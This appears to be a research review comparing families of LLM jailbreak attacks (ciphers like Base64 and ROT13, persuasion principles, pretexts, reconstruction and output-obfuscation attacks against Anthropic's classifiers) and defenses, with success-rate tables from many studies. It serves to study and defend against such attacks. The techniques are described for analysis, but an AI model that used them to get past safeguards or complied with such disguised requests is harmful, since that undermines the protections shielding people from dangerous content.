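Yuan and colleagues recommended extending safety training to ciphers. A developer converts harmful requests that the model already refuses into Base64, Morse code and other formats, and pairs each one with a refusal. The training set also needs harmless requests in the same formats, with helpful answers, or the model may learn to refuse anything encoded. Training on both should make the model less likely to comply with harmful requests in those formats.

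Covering every format is difficult because formats can be stacked. With 20 formats, there are 380 ways to stack two and 6,840 ways to stack three. Models cannot read most of these combinations today, but Wei and colleagues expected each generation to read more formats, and suggested that GPT-5 might follow ROT13 where GPT-4 could not. A developer who adds formats to refusal training one by one therefore has to keep adding them as general training teaches the model to read more, unless refusals learned in some formats carry over to the rest.

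### Working out the meaning first

The other fix is to train the model to work out what a request means before deciding whether to answer. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes one such method for reasoning models, which write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they reply. The method teaches the model OpenAI's rules directly. OpenAI argued that earlier models had to answer instantly and infer the rules from thousands of labeled examples.

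OpenAI first trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without safety data. It then gives a model prompts along with the relevant safety rules, and the model writes answers whose reasoning refers to those rules. A second model, which also has the rules, scores the results, and OpenAI filters out the poor ones. OpenAI then removes the rules from the prompts and trains the model on the remaining examples, so the model has to recall the rules by itself. Finally, during reinforcement learning, the model answers more prompts and the scoring model rewards good answers.

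OpenAI's main example is a request in ROT13, the cipher that GPT-4 could barely read. The user asks how to take payments without the police tracing them, and tells the model not to print the decoded message. o1 decodes the text letter by letter in its chain of thought, identifies the attempt to trick it, compares the request with the rules, and refuses.

If checking the decoded meaning of requests works in general, greater capability would no longer be a liability. Suppose a model can read 90% of encoded requests and complies with 70% of those it reads, so it gives harmful answers 63% of the time. If it checks the decoded meaning and complies with only 3% of the requests it reads, the rate falls to 2.7%, and perfect reading would raise it only to 3%. The same check would also cover every format the model can decode in its reasoning, including formats absent from the training data.

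A single example chosen by the developer is weak evidence that the habit is reliable. OpenAI also reported that o1 resisted a standard set of jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, while refusing fewer harmless prompts, but did not separate the encoded attacks from the others. *STAR-1* (2025) made an open version of the method. It sorts about 41,000 instructions into eight safety categories, attaches the matching rules to each, and has the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 write answers based on them.

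More capable models are not automatically better at resisting jailbreaks. In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute reported that capability benchmark scores explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted jailbreaks. Within half a year, the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours, which Davies attributed to investment in safeguards rather than to greater intelligence.

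Interpreting a request also helps a model less when the request relies on a pretext than when it is encoded. Once decoded, a Base64 request is a plain harmful request, which the model is trained to refuse. When someone claims to be a nurse and asks about dangerous doses, the request is already in plain language, but the model still has to judge whether the claim is true. Careful reasoning may lead it to accept a plausible lie.

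### How simple encodings fare now

Few published tests report results for simple encodings separately. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing v0.5 of the Jailbreak Benchmark from MLCommons*, tested 39 open-weight models with public jailbreak techniques. The share of safe answers fell from 79.9% without an attack to 60.1% with one. According to MLCommons, the industry group behind the benchmark, the techniques included encodings, role-play, misdirection and switching between languages. Goel and colleagues withheld the names of the techniques and models, so people outside the project can't tell which results are for encodings.

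Every technique in the benchmark except the weakest lowered the share of safe answers by more than 30 percentage points on at least one model. So at least one encoding was still very effective against at least one open-weight model in 2025, unless the weakest technique was the only encoding tested.

Franco's 2026 experiments imply a much lower Base64 success rate on Claude than the 38% Wei and colleagues had measured on Claude v1.3 three years earlier. Base64 was one of the six fixed templates, which together succeeded 80 times against Opus 4.8. Even if Base64 had produced all 80 successes, its success rate would have been only 1.0%. The two studies used different requests and judging, but that is unlikely to explain such a large drop. Some more elaborate ciphers still get past recent systems.

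The fixed role-play script among Franco's templates also succeeded at most 1.0% of the time on Opus 4.8. The apparent shift from encoded to semantic attacks may therefore be partly a shift from fixed prompts to ones that attackers write for each occasion, which is easier to do in fluent language than in Base64.

Sun, Lam and colleagues (2026) state in *Structured Semantic Cloaking for Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models* that modern safeguards have made many surface obfuscations ineffective. However, they were presenting a rival kind of attack, which gave them an incentive to say so.

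### Persuasion

Researchers began to study persuasion systematically while encodings still worked well. *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (2024), by Zeng and colleagues, applied persuasion methods from social science to harmful requests. Giarrusso and colleagues count forty techniques in it, grouped into thirteen strategies such as appeals to authority, emotion and urgency.

*Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent experiment, from the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania. The researchers asked three reasoning models for help making regulated drugs or their ingredients. They used Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, which are smaller members of their families. The persuasion techniques came from the seven principles of the psychologist Robert Cialdini,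 who was one of the researchers. For each principle, the researchers wrote a persuasive prompt and a control prompt of similar length and tone. They ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, principle and prompt type, 126,000 in all.

Persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. The rate increased for all 21 pairings of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. The table gives the averages across models and substances.

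| Principle | Control | Persuasive prompt | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment: an easier request comes first | 47% | 83% | 36 |
| Unity: a shared identity, such as family | 23% | 45% | 22 |
| Social proof: other people do the same | 57% | 76% | 19 |
| Authority: an expert is asking | 25% | 35% | 10 |
| Scarcity: time is running out | 54% | 63% | 9 |
| Liking: praise for the model | 19% | 26% | 7 |
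| Reciprocity: the user has done a favor | 24% | 31% | 7 |

Persuasion can have a larger effect in single cases. In an example from Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards*, Claude Haiku 4.5 was prompted to play a chemistry student. The model complied 6% of the time when a stranger asked the student how to make a steroid, and 66% of the time when the student's sister asked. The article also reports that persuasion more than doubled the odds of compliance overall, but the odds rose by a factor of 1.93, and the compliance rate rose by less than half.

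The 35% baseline comes from substances that Meincke and colleagues chose after a pilot because the models sometimes helped with them and sometimes refused. This left room to measure an effect in either direction. They also counted partial answers as help, such as a list of ingredients without quantities or temperatures. The baseline therefore does not show how often these models help with drug requests in general. Persuasion may have much less effect on requests that models refuse almost every time, which are the requests most jailbreak tests use.

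Commitment accounts for a good part of the result. It spreads the request over two turns, so it resembles a compositional attack as much as a reframing. Without it, persuasion raises average compliance from about 34% to 46%. Compliance also ranges from 19% to 57% across the control prompts, none of which was meant to persuade, and that spread is more than twice the average effect of persuasion. Some controls already put the request in a setting, such as a conversation with a chemistry student, so the experiment measures the effect of adding one social cue, not the full effect of reframing.

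An earlier experiment by the same group found a larger effect on GPT-4o mini, an older model without a reasoning stage. Compliance rose from 33.4% to 72.1% across 28,000 conversations. The older experiment also used easier requests, such as asking the model to insult the user, so the smaller effect on the newer models may not be due to reasoning.

Meincke and Shapiro explain in Eric Dolan's news article *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (2026) that newer models sometimes detect a persuasion tactic, and that compliance rates then "plummet". The researchers therefore had to make their prompts subtler, for instance by burying a deadline among dull technical details to apply time pressure. This is a small but direct case of displacement, because the models' resistance to one prompt led the researchers to write another. The shift was from obvious to subtle persuasion, however,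 and did not involve encodings.

### Testing a repair on both families

The gap between the two families should be smaller than the argument about the nurse suggests if training a model to interpret requests also helps against pretexts. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, tested this on three models. They collected 100 disguised harmful requests and had a larger model write the real intent behind each, followed by a safe answer. They mixed these with at least five times as many harmless requests, also labeled with their intent, and trained each model to state the intent before answering.

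For comparison, other copies of the models received extra refusal training on plain harmful requests. The table gives the share of 100 harmful requests for which an attack got an answer with the highest harmfulness score. PAIR is the automated attack that SmoothLLM only partly stopped.

| Model | Training | PAIR | Nested fiction | Template with optimized suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None added | 88% | 49% | 90% |
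| | Plain refusals | 98% | 37% | 92% |
| | Intent first | 19% | 0% | 7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None added | 99% | 63% | 99% |
| | Plain refusals | 100% | 5% | 94% |
| | Intent first | 22% | 6% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | None added | 98% | 86% | 63% |
| | Plain refusals | 96% | 69% | 48% |
| | Intent first | 40% | 0% | 0% |

Plain refusal training did almost nothing against PAIR. All three models already refused all 100 plain requests, so further training on such requests taught them little about recognizing fluently disguised ones. Training the models to state a request's intent first cut PAIR's success by more than half on each model and nearly eliminated the success of nested fiction. Competing objectives therefore seem easier to fix than Wei and colleagues expected, at least against these attacks. However, PAIR still succeeded on 40% of requests to GPT-4.1 mini after this training.

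Only the intent training included disguised requests, so some of the gain may come from practice on jailbreaks rather than from stating the intent. Yeo and colleagues also tried asking models without this training to analyze the intent first. This stopped the nested fiction attack completely on all three models, but PAIR still succeeded for 32% of requests on Llama, 60% on GPT-4.1 mini and 89% on Qwen.

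They left out the cipher attack of Yuan and colleagues, along with optimized suffixes and some other methods, because it succeeded less than half the time even on undefended models. The choice is reasonable for a team with limited computing time, but it removes the comparison that would show whether the repair helps more with encodings or with pretexts. It also leaves a gap in the literature, because researchers stop measuring an attack once it becomes weaker, and a 40% success rate then goes unreported just as a rate of zero would.

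*TERM* (2026), which proposes a defense that adjusts a model's internal signals, has a design better suited to the question. It tests each model under every defense with the same attack prompts, which include a cipher, a persona prompt and requests nested in fictional scenarios. The results can therefore be used to compare these families of attack before and after a repair, though the repair is neither of the two described here. Because the prompts stay fixed, the test can show whether some attacks stop working, but not whether attackers switch to others.

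## Which techniques succeed in taxonomy studies

Taxonomy studies sort attacks into families and compare how often each family works. They cover more attacks than tests of a repair, which usually compare a handful. If developers have dealt with encodings but not with pretexts, encodings should rank near the bottom, and in several of these studies they do. But the rankings depend heavily on how the researchers labeled the attacks and what they counted as a success.

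### The Sapienza challenge

Giarrusso and colleagues ran their red-teaming exercise at Sapienza University of Rome with 48 master's students. Each student had two hours to attack Minerva, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on Italian and English text. The nine tasks included getting the model to produce biased statements, dangerous instructions or invented facts, or to reveal a secret word. The students worked mostly in Italian and produced 1,364 conversations, of which 185 (13.6%) succeeded. The researchers then labeled each conversation by hand with the techniques it used.

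The table gives the ASR for each family, which here means the share of its conversations in which the attack succeeded. The last column gives a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true success rates consistent with the counts.

| Family | Successes | ASR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made automatic triggers | 12 of 51 | 23.5% | 14–37% |
| Context poisoning | 34 of 198 | 17.2% | 13–23% |
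| Impersonation and fiction | 105 of 696 | 15.1% | 13–18% |
| Persuasion | 36 of 250 | 14.4% | 11–19% |
| Cognitive overload | 38 of 289 | 13.1% | 10–18% |
| Goal conflict | 74 of 624 | 11.9% | 10–15% |
| Privilege escalation | 11 of 100 | 11.0% | 6–19% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | 13 of 139 | 9.4% | 6–15% |
| No technique | 7 of 110 | 6.4% | 3–13% |

In context poisoning, the attacker plants false facts or bad examples in the conversation, or makes the requests more harmful step by step. In cognitive overload, the attacker buries the request in a long or complicated task. Goal conflict means giving the model instructions that compete with its safety training, and privilege escalation means claiming special access. The automatic triggers are strings, such as optimized suffixes, that earlier researchers found by computer search.

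Encoding has the lowest rate of the seven main families, but most of the differences are too small to trust. The p-value is about 0.15 for the gap between encoding and persuasion, and about 0.08 for the gap between encoding and impersonation. The difference between encoding and context poisoning is significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.04), but not after correcting for comparing encoding with six other families. These counts also can't establish whether encoding worked better than asking plainly. Confirming a true difference between 9.4% and 14.4% would take about 650 conversations per family.

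Without a correction for multiple comparisons, impersonation, persuasion and context poisoning each succeed significantly more often than plain requests. After correcting for the eight comparisons, only the automatic triggers do, and context poisoning narrowly misses the threshold. These calculations overstate the evidence because they treat the conversations as independent, when the 48 students produced about 28 each and many branched from a shared beginning. The tasks also differed greatly in difficulty. One, which asked students to get around an arbitrary restriction, had a 48% success rate, so a family of techniques that students happened to use on that task would look more effective than it was.

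Counting only successes would exaggerate how much better impersonation works than encoding. Impersonation appears in 57% of the successful conversations and encoding in 7%, a ratio of about eight to one. Most of that gap exists because students tried impersonation five times as often, and its success rate was only 1.6 times as high.

Minerva is also a small model and may have been unable to read some of the encodings. The low success rate of encoding attacks could then be due to the model's limited ability rather than its defenses, as with GPT-3.5 Turbo and Base64 in 2023.

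Most of the conversations combined techniques. In combined attacks, telling the model how to begin its answer succeeded 31.1% of the time. The most effective pair, which added a legitimate goal alongside the harmful one, succeeded in 6 of 20 conversations (30%). A well-known family of persona prompts that mixes fiction with conflicting goals succeeded in 7 of 22 (31.8%). Gradual escalation used alone succeeded in 12 of 36 (33.3%), slightly more often than either combination. The students decided when to combine techniques and may have done so after simpler attempts failed, so only a controlled test can show whether combining them helps.

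### How labels change the ranking

The counts for the seven main families add up to 2,296, far more than the number of conversations, because one conversation can use several techniques. For example, a successful conversation that combines a persona, a persuasive plea and an instruction to ignore earlier rules adds a success to three families, regardless of which technique caused it. This overlap tends to make the families' success rates more similar and may hide real differences between them.

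The ranking also depends on how techniques are grouped. Giarrusso and colleagues' encoding family includes Base64 and misspellings, but also paraphrases, euphemisms, requests in rare languages and instructions hidden in code comments. A fluent paraphrase that disguises a harmful aim is a semantic reframing, so some of the family's 13 successes may belong with the semantic attacks. The researchers also counted optimized suffixes separately, although these add noise to the text and are therefore surface obfuscations. Adding these automatic triggers to the encoding family gives 25 successes in 190 conversations, or 13.2%, which would move the family from last place to the middle of the table.

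The encoding figure is still harder to interpret because of one subtype, conversations that relied only on a special trigger word or phrase, which succeeded in 12 of 41 attempts. Giarrusso and colleagues list this technique under encoding, but the 12 successes may be the same ones they counted as automatic attacks. If they belong to encoding, the other encoding techniques succeeded in only 1 of 98 conversations.

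Other papers group these techniques differently. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives rewording its own family. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counts harmless-looking synonyms as obfuscation, and *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses* (Dhahbi and Thimmaraju, 2026) groups euphemisms with swapped characters. Huang and colleagues put a rewording attack in a family of attacks that use an AI model to write the prompts, and put nested fiction in the same "implicit" family as encrypted requests. Pooling these papers' results by family name would therefore mix results for ciphers with results for fictional stories.

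Automatic labeling does not yet solve the problem. Giarrusso and colleagues gave GPT-5 the user's side of 91 successful jailbreak conversations, and it recognized 66% as jailbreak attempts, or 78% with the taxonomy in its instructions. It was much worse at naming the techniques, finding on average only 26% of the researchers' family labels even with the taxonomy.

### Seventeen attacks and eight defenses

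Chu and colleagues compared 17 attacks on nine models released before 2025, using 160 questions that break the usage policies of major AI companies. They then added eight external defenses, including a perplexity filter, Erase-and-Check and several guard classifiers. The table shows some of the results, averaged over the models each attack could run on. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of questions that got a harmful answer.

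| Attack | Family in the study | No added defense | All eight defenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base64 | Obfuscation | 16% | 2% |
| Translation into Zulu | Obfuscation | 30% | 4% |
| Split-up request with harmless synonyms | Obfuscation | 63% | 36% |
| AIM persona prompt | Human-written | 62% | 0% |
| Fixed template refined by random search | Heuristic | 87% | 0% |
| Optimized suffix | Feedback | 57% | 2% |
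| PAIR | Feedback | 64% | 16% |
| TAP, an extension of PAIR that explores several rewrites | Feedback | 65% | 19% |

The obfuscation family includes both the weakest attack in the table, Base64, and the one that held up best against the defenses. Base64 got fewer answers than asking the questions plainly, which worked 42% of the time. That baseline is high largely because models rarely refuse some of the questions, such as requests for campaign material, which break the companies' rules but don't look dangerous. For questions about illegal activities, the baseline was only 3%.

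Averages also hide large differences between models. The Zulu translations succeeded 76% of the time on GPT-4 but 18% on Vicuna, which could barely use the language. AIM succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4 and never on Llama 3 or Llama 3.1. On Llama 3.1, the Zulu translations succeeded 21% of the time, more often than any of the three persona prompts that Chu and colleagues tested. Someone who studied only that model could have concluded that hardening pushes attackers toward obscure languages.

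The defenses provide an unusually clear example of attrition because each attack used the same method with and without them. Four attacks kept an ASR above 15% when all eight defenses were active: PAIR, TAP, the attack with synonyms, and a method that optimizes a suffix while keeping it readable. If the 16 attacks in this test count equally, those four accounted for 29% of all successes without the defenses and 83% with them. Their share rose even though their own successes fell by more than 60%, because the other attacks' successes fell further.

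Attacks that alter a prompt's spelling and attacks that rely on its meaning each survived some defenses and failed against others. A small classifier called Prompt Guard cut the success rate of the persona prompts to zero, even though they are fluent role-play, but left Base64's at 16%. The perplexity filter stopped most of the Zulu requests and optimized suffixes but none of the persona prompts. Chu and colleagues attribute the pattern to how much an attack's prompts vary. Attacks that start from a known template produce similar prompts, which a classifier can learn to recognize, while PAIR and TAP write a new prompt for each question.

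### Swapped letters and stated purposes

Dhahbi and Thimmaraju tested newer models, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, as they stood in January 2026. They divided safeguards into four checkpoints by whether each examines the input or the output, and whether it looks for literal wording or intent. They designed 13 techniques, each meant to get past one checkpoint, and applied them to 81 harmful requests.

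A judge rated each answer from 0 for a full refusal to 3 for full compliance. The weighted success rate is the average rating divided by 3:

weighted rate = (1/n) × Σᵢ (ratingᵢ ÷ 3)

so an answer that reveals a few details counts as a third of a success, and one that reveals most of the information as two thirds. The table gives this weighted rate.

| Technique | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
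|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 7% | 7% | 21% |
| Letters swapped for symbols | 7% | 5% | 15% |
| Request split into pieces within one prompt | 7% | 5% | 16% |
| Euphemisms | 16% | 15% | 34% |
| Fiction | 54% | 35% | 83% |
| Academic research as the purpose | 58% | 41% | 58% |
| Prevention as the purpose | 69% | 60% | 80% |
| Question about detecting the crime | 86% | 87% | 82% |

Requests with swapped letters and split requests scored slightly below plain requests on all three models. Each difference is small for a sample of 81 requests, but there is no sign that either technique helps. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju also read some of Claude's answers and found that Claude pointed out the attempt to split the request before refusing. In these cases, splitting the request made its aim more obvious. Splitting is a simple compositional attack, so its failure is also evidence that composition alone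 does not make an attack stronger.

The fluent techniques seem far more effective, but the size of the effect depends on the scoring. The four techniques that supply a legitimate purpose or setting raised Claude's full-compliance rate only from 2% to 3%, but its weighted rate from 7% to 45%. On Gemini, they raised full compliance from 11% to 33%. The fluent techniques drew more information out of all three models, but on Claude they almost never produced the complete answer that most other studies require.

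The techniques aimed at output had the highest success rates, so Dhahbi and Thimmaraju conclude that output safeguards are the weakest part of these systems. Their design cannot establish this because the prompts aimed at output also stated a legitimate purpose for the request, as the researchers acknowledge, and therefore combined two techniques.

### When the answer is to a different question

Asking how investigators detect identity theft is different from asking how to commit it, and a helpful answer may be legitimate. Whether it also amounts to instructions for the crime depends on its content. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju's judge received the category of harm but not the original request, so it could not check whether the answer satisfied that request. The judge matched human ratings for 91 of 100 answers, but the technique that changes the question most also has some of the highest scores,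 which is what a lenient judge would produce.

This kind of error can be large. Huang and colleagues hand-labeled 330 answers from GPT-4o mini, none of which contained an obvious refusal. The annotators counted an answer as a success only if it fully addressed the original harmful question, and about 73 did.

The lenient benchmark judge in that test was the one from *JailbreakRadar*. Its reported error rates imply that it flagged about 305 of the 330 answers, including 72 of the real successes and 233 of the 257 failures. In terms of the formula for measured success:

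measured rate = 98.6% × 22.1% + 90.7% × 77.9% ≈ 92%

A true success rate of 22% therefore appeared as 92%.

Chu and colleagues reported that their judge agreed with human labels on 94.8% of 640 random answers. The two results are compatible because a random sample contains many plain refusals, which are easy to recognize, whereas Huang and colleagues kept only the difficult cases and required a complete answer. They also ran the judge on GPT-4o mini, a smaller model than the GPT-4 Turbo that Chu and colleagues used.

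Lenient judging inflates some attacks' success rates more than others. Suppose two attacks each obtain a complete harmful answer for 20 of 100 requests. The first leaves the requests unchanged, and the model refuses the other 80. A lenient judge still counts those refusals as failures, so the measured success rate is 20%. The second rewrites each request, and the model refuses 20 times but gives cooperative answers to the altered question 60 times. If the judge counts 90% of those 60 answers as successes, the measured rate is 74%.

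In an example from Huang and colleagues, an attack scrambled a request for a book promoting violence against a group of people and placed it in a programming task. The model unscrambled the request and returned code with a publishing plan, which recommended researching the subject, editing the manuscript and designing a cover. It had complied with the form of the task but had not written any of the book.

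This bias affects both surface and semantic attacks. It can overstate the success of a pretext that softens the original question, automatic rewrites that drift away from it, or a puzzle that the model solves badly. A ranking made with a lenient judge therefore partly reflects which attacks keep the model responding, and is a weaker guide to which ones obtain dangerous information.

Strict judges can also miss real successes. StrongREJECT, another benchmark's judge, recognized only about a quarter of them in the same test. A method built on the guard classifier Llama Guard labeled every answer a failure, yet its accuracy was 78% because most of the answers were failures. Using a stronger judging model did not reliably fix the problem. When Huang and colleagues ran StrongREJECT's instructions on GPT-5.1, the judge no longer recognized any real successes.

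### Whether some families fade faster

A retest by Chu and colleagues provides the best evidence on how quickly different attack families stop working. They ran 12 attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks from January to August 2024. After OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-3.5 behind its public service in mid-February, every attack except PAIR became less effective against it. The human-written persona prompts and most obfuscation attacks lost much of their effect, while PAIR, TAP and an automated method that mutates templates held up relatively well. GPT-4 kept the same version number throughout, and its results changed little, apart from small declines for Base64 and one persona prompt.

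GPT-4 serves as a rough control. The same attacks were run on both models on the same dates, and the large drop appeared only in the model whose version OpenAI had changed, so a change in the questions or the judge is an unlikely cause. The update affected both fluent role-play and encodings, so it is better evidence for a difference between fixed and freshly written prompts than for one between attacks that rely on meaning and attacks that rely on spelling. The stability of PAIR and TAP is less certain because they repeatedly rewrite requests, and some of their apparent successes may be answers to altered questions, which this judge tends to accept.

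Huang and colleagues' rerun across 12 models covers a longer period, but it does not compare how fast each family declined. They also generated the attack prompts in advance, using Llama 2 or GPT-4o mini for attacks that needed a model to work on, and reused them on every target. PAIR normally changes its prompt in response to the model it is attacking. Because its prompts were fixed here, a decline shows only that old prompts stopped working. A new run of PAIR against the newer model might still succeed.

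Fang and colleagues avoided some of this problem by rebuilding the attacks as working programs. Their system uses AI agents to read a paper on a jailbreak, write the code and check it against the paper. They reproduced 30 attacks, with success rates that differed from the published ones by 5.7 percentage points on average and 20 at most. Some were higher and some lower, so the overall average was only 0.26 points above the published one. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Huang and colleagues' finding that several attacks fell well short of their published results, because Fang and colleagues copied each paper's own standard of success where they could. Their results show that other people can roughly repeat the measurements, including any leniency in the judging.

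The study ran all 30 attacks on ten models, with GPT-4o as the only judge. The average attack success rate (ASR), here the share of harmful requests on which an attack succeeded, was 78.8% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 74.5% on GPT-4o and 29.5% on GPT-5.1. Most of the original papers had reported results on GPT-4 or GPT-4o, so part of the decline may have occurred because the attacks were not tuned for GPT-5.1.

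After the decline, fluent attacks were not clearly the most successful. Across the ten models, rewording had the lowest average success rate of the families that Fang and colleagues discuss, at 39.3%, compared with 60.1% for stories, roles and other contextual settings and 66.0% for formal structures such as code or database queries. On GPT-5.1, nested fiction failed every time. So did TAP, which writes fresh, fluent prompts and had succeeded 86% of the time in the reproduction on GPT-4o.

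The family averages rest on few attacks and can mislead. Of the 30 attacks, three use rewording, three use formal structures, and eleven use what Fang and colleagues call obfuscation, which hides the request in a puzzle or other form from which the model must reconstruct it. The obfuscation attacks had an average success rate of 26.0% on GPT-5.1, but two variants of one method reached 94% and 90%, the highest rates reported for that model. The other nine averaged about 11%. On GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, all 30 attacks averaged 9%, but one obfuscation attack succeeded 82% of the time.

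The publication dates in this collection do not show a shift from obfuscation to semantic strategies either. All four attacks from 2023 use a contextual setting. Five of the eight from 2024 use obfuscation, as do six of the 18 from 2025, so researchers were still publishing new ways to disguise requests two years after the first automated fluent attacks. Fang and colleagues included only attacks from papers that used one of two standard sets of harmful requests, so the collection is not a random sample of the literature.

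## Two generations of Anthropic's guard classifiers

In most of the comparisons above, researchers chose the attacks in advance. Anthropic, however, has paid outsiders to break its guard classifiers by whatever methods they liked, and has described which methods worked. The outsiders knew what defense they faced and could adapt to it, so their choices are more direct evidence of how attackers respond.

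### Rules, examples and two filters

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first generation, which Anthropic built to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It starts from a "constitution", a plain-language list of subjects to allow and block. For example, the rules on chemical weapons allow an explanation of household chemicals but forbid help with purifying restricted ones.

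These rules mostly concern the subject of a request rather than the reason for it. Someone who pretends to be a chemist gains little if the classifier would block the answer for a real chemist too. Such a filter should therefore make pretexts less effective and hiding the subject more useful, which is the reverse of the shift in the usual account.

Anthropic used language models to turn the rules into training data. A model without refusal training wrote requests and answers for the categories on both lists. Anthropic then translated and paraphrased these examples and rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks, sometimes combining several changes. It also altered harmless examples in these ways so that the classifiers would not treat a disguise alone as a sign of harm. Another model invented new jailbreaks based on descriptions of known ones. The training set therefore included surface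 obfuscation, semantic reframing and compositional attacks from the start.

The system has two classifiers. The input classifier examines the whole prompt, and its training also covered attempts to set up a private code for the answer. The output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it, without seeing the prompt. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold. By the end of training, the estimate after *t* tokens is

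max( σ(z₁), σ(z₂), …, σ(zₜ) )

where zᵢ is the classifier's raw score at token *i* and σ converts it to a probability. This maximum can rise but never fall, which matches how the filter works in practice, because the system cannot take back a decision to stop. It also teaches the classifier not to react too early, since a harmless ending cannot cancel a false alarm.

### Paid attackers against the prototype

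Anthropic ran the first test through HackerOne, a company that manages rewards for people who report security flaws. It invited 405 people, of whom an estimated 183 were active. They tried to get a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten questions about these weapons, for up to $15,000 per report. Sharma and colleagues told them how the system was built and, for most of the program, gave them one retry after feedback on which answers had passed. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

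Participants looked for a universal jailbreak, one strategy that works on most harmful requests in a domain. Anthropic focuses on these because making such a weapon takes many steps. If an attacker has an independent 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each of ten steps, the chance of getting detailed answers for all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. Nine met that standard for more than six questions. One other report described a jailbreak that seemed universal at first, but it exploited a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier flagged the output. The prototype was far too strict for real use, since it refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic.

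In a survey, participants said they had tried role-play, gradual escalation, encodings, text inside images and splitting a task into harmless-looking parts. Two other strategies stood out in the best reports: rewording a question so that it seemed to concern an ordinary substance, and getting the model to write a very long answer. None of the successful attacks used the famous universal jailbreaks that don't hide the harmful aim.

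People tried encodings and did best with fluent rewording, but Sharma and colleagues concluded that the best reports had mainly exploited the grading. The result therefore supports the usual account less than it appears to. A reworded question may have a harmless answer that shares some terms with the dangerous one, and a long answer gains points by mentioning many things. Huang and colleagues found the same bias toward altered questions in other judges.

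Sharma and colleagues later reran a random tenth of the prompts on several versions of the system. A model without any safety training gave a harmful answer to only about 16% of them, a low rate that the researchers attribute to participants changing the meaning of the questions. Refusal training lowered the rate to 14%, adding the input classifier lowered it to 2%, and using both classifiers lowered it to 0.5%.

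### Ciphers in the public demo

Anthropic then trained smaller classifiers that refused far fewer harmless requests. On 5,000 real conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. In automated tests, they cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post with the same title as the paper, reports on a week-long public test of a guarded Claude in February 2025. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours and sent more than 300,000 messages. No one got Claude to answer all eight questions about chemical weapons in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks to be universal.

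Anthropic's list of the most successful strategies starts with ciphers and encodings aimed at the output classifier. It also includes role-play, replacing dangerous words with harmless ones, and prompt injection, which means planting instructions that the model then follows. The list is not ranked, and Anthropic published no counts of attempts or successes by strategy. Still, encodings were prominent against this system even though Anthropic had trained it on disguised text, and they had not been among the two leading strategies against the prototype.

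The demo had different participants and questions from the prototype test, and an automatic grader that gave quick feedback. If the demo used the more permissive classifiers that Anthropic had developed for everyday use, it may also have let through some encodings that the prototype blocked. The mix of successful attacks can therefore change when a developer moves a threshold, even if attackers use the same methods.

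The layers may also encourage attackers to combine techniques, because an attack has to get past the input classifier, the model's own refusal training and the output classifier. Role-play may get the model to comply, but a detailed recipe in plain English would still set off the output classifier. A cipher hides the recipe but does not overcome the model's refusal training, so an attacker who needs both effects has to use both techniques.

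### Split requests and disguised answers

Anthropic kept testing this design and described two weaknesses in January 2026. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) calls one of them a reconstruction attack. The attacker scatters pieces of a harmful request through harmless material, such as a long block of code, and has the model put them together. In the bakery example, a customer might hide the words of the lemon cake question in a delivery list and ask the chatbot to pick them out and answer. Because the words are scattered, the input classifier detects only a delivery list.

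This is a compositional attack, and it worked here although the simpler splitting that Dhahbi and Thimmaraju tried had not helped. Scattering the pieces of a request may get it past a separate filter even if it doesn't make the model more likely to comply. A test against a whole system may therefore be weak evidence of a technique's effect on any one layer.

The other weakness is output obfuscation, in which the attacker has the model disguise its answer. Participants had Claude refer to chemicals as food flavorings, or describe a process through metaphors and riddles. The customer in the bakery might ask the chatbot to call the lemons "clouds" and the sugar "snow". The output classifier would then receive what looks like a paragraph about the weather, because the substitutions are explained in the question, which it doesn't receive.

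Cunningham and colleagues note that many disguised answers don't need such a key. Anyone who knows Base64 can decode an answer written in it without seeing the question. Their output obfuscation category therefore includes both fluent metaphors and encodings that change only the characters, so a rise in it would not by itself support or contradict the idea that attacks are becoming more semantic. Their example of a reconstruction attack also mixes the families, since it asks for an answer with extra characters between the letters.

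Disguising the answer is pointless against a model with no output filter, and it often makes the answer worse, a loss researchers call the jailbreak tax. Attackers accept this loss only because a filter would otherwise block the answer. This is good evidence that output classifiers lead attackers to disguise answers, which is a form of displacement. It is weaker evidence about when the shift happened. Successful participants in the 2025 demo were already using ciphers and substitute words, and Anthropic had expected private codes when it trained the first input classifier.

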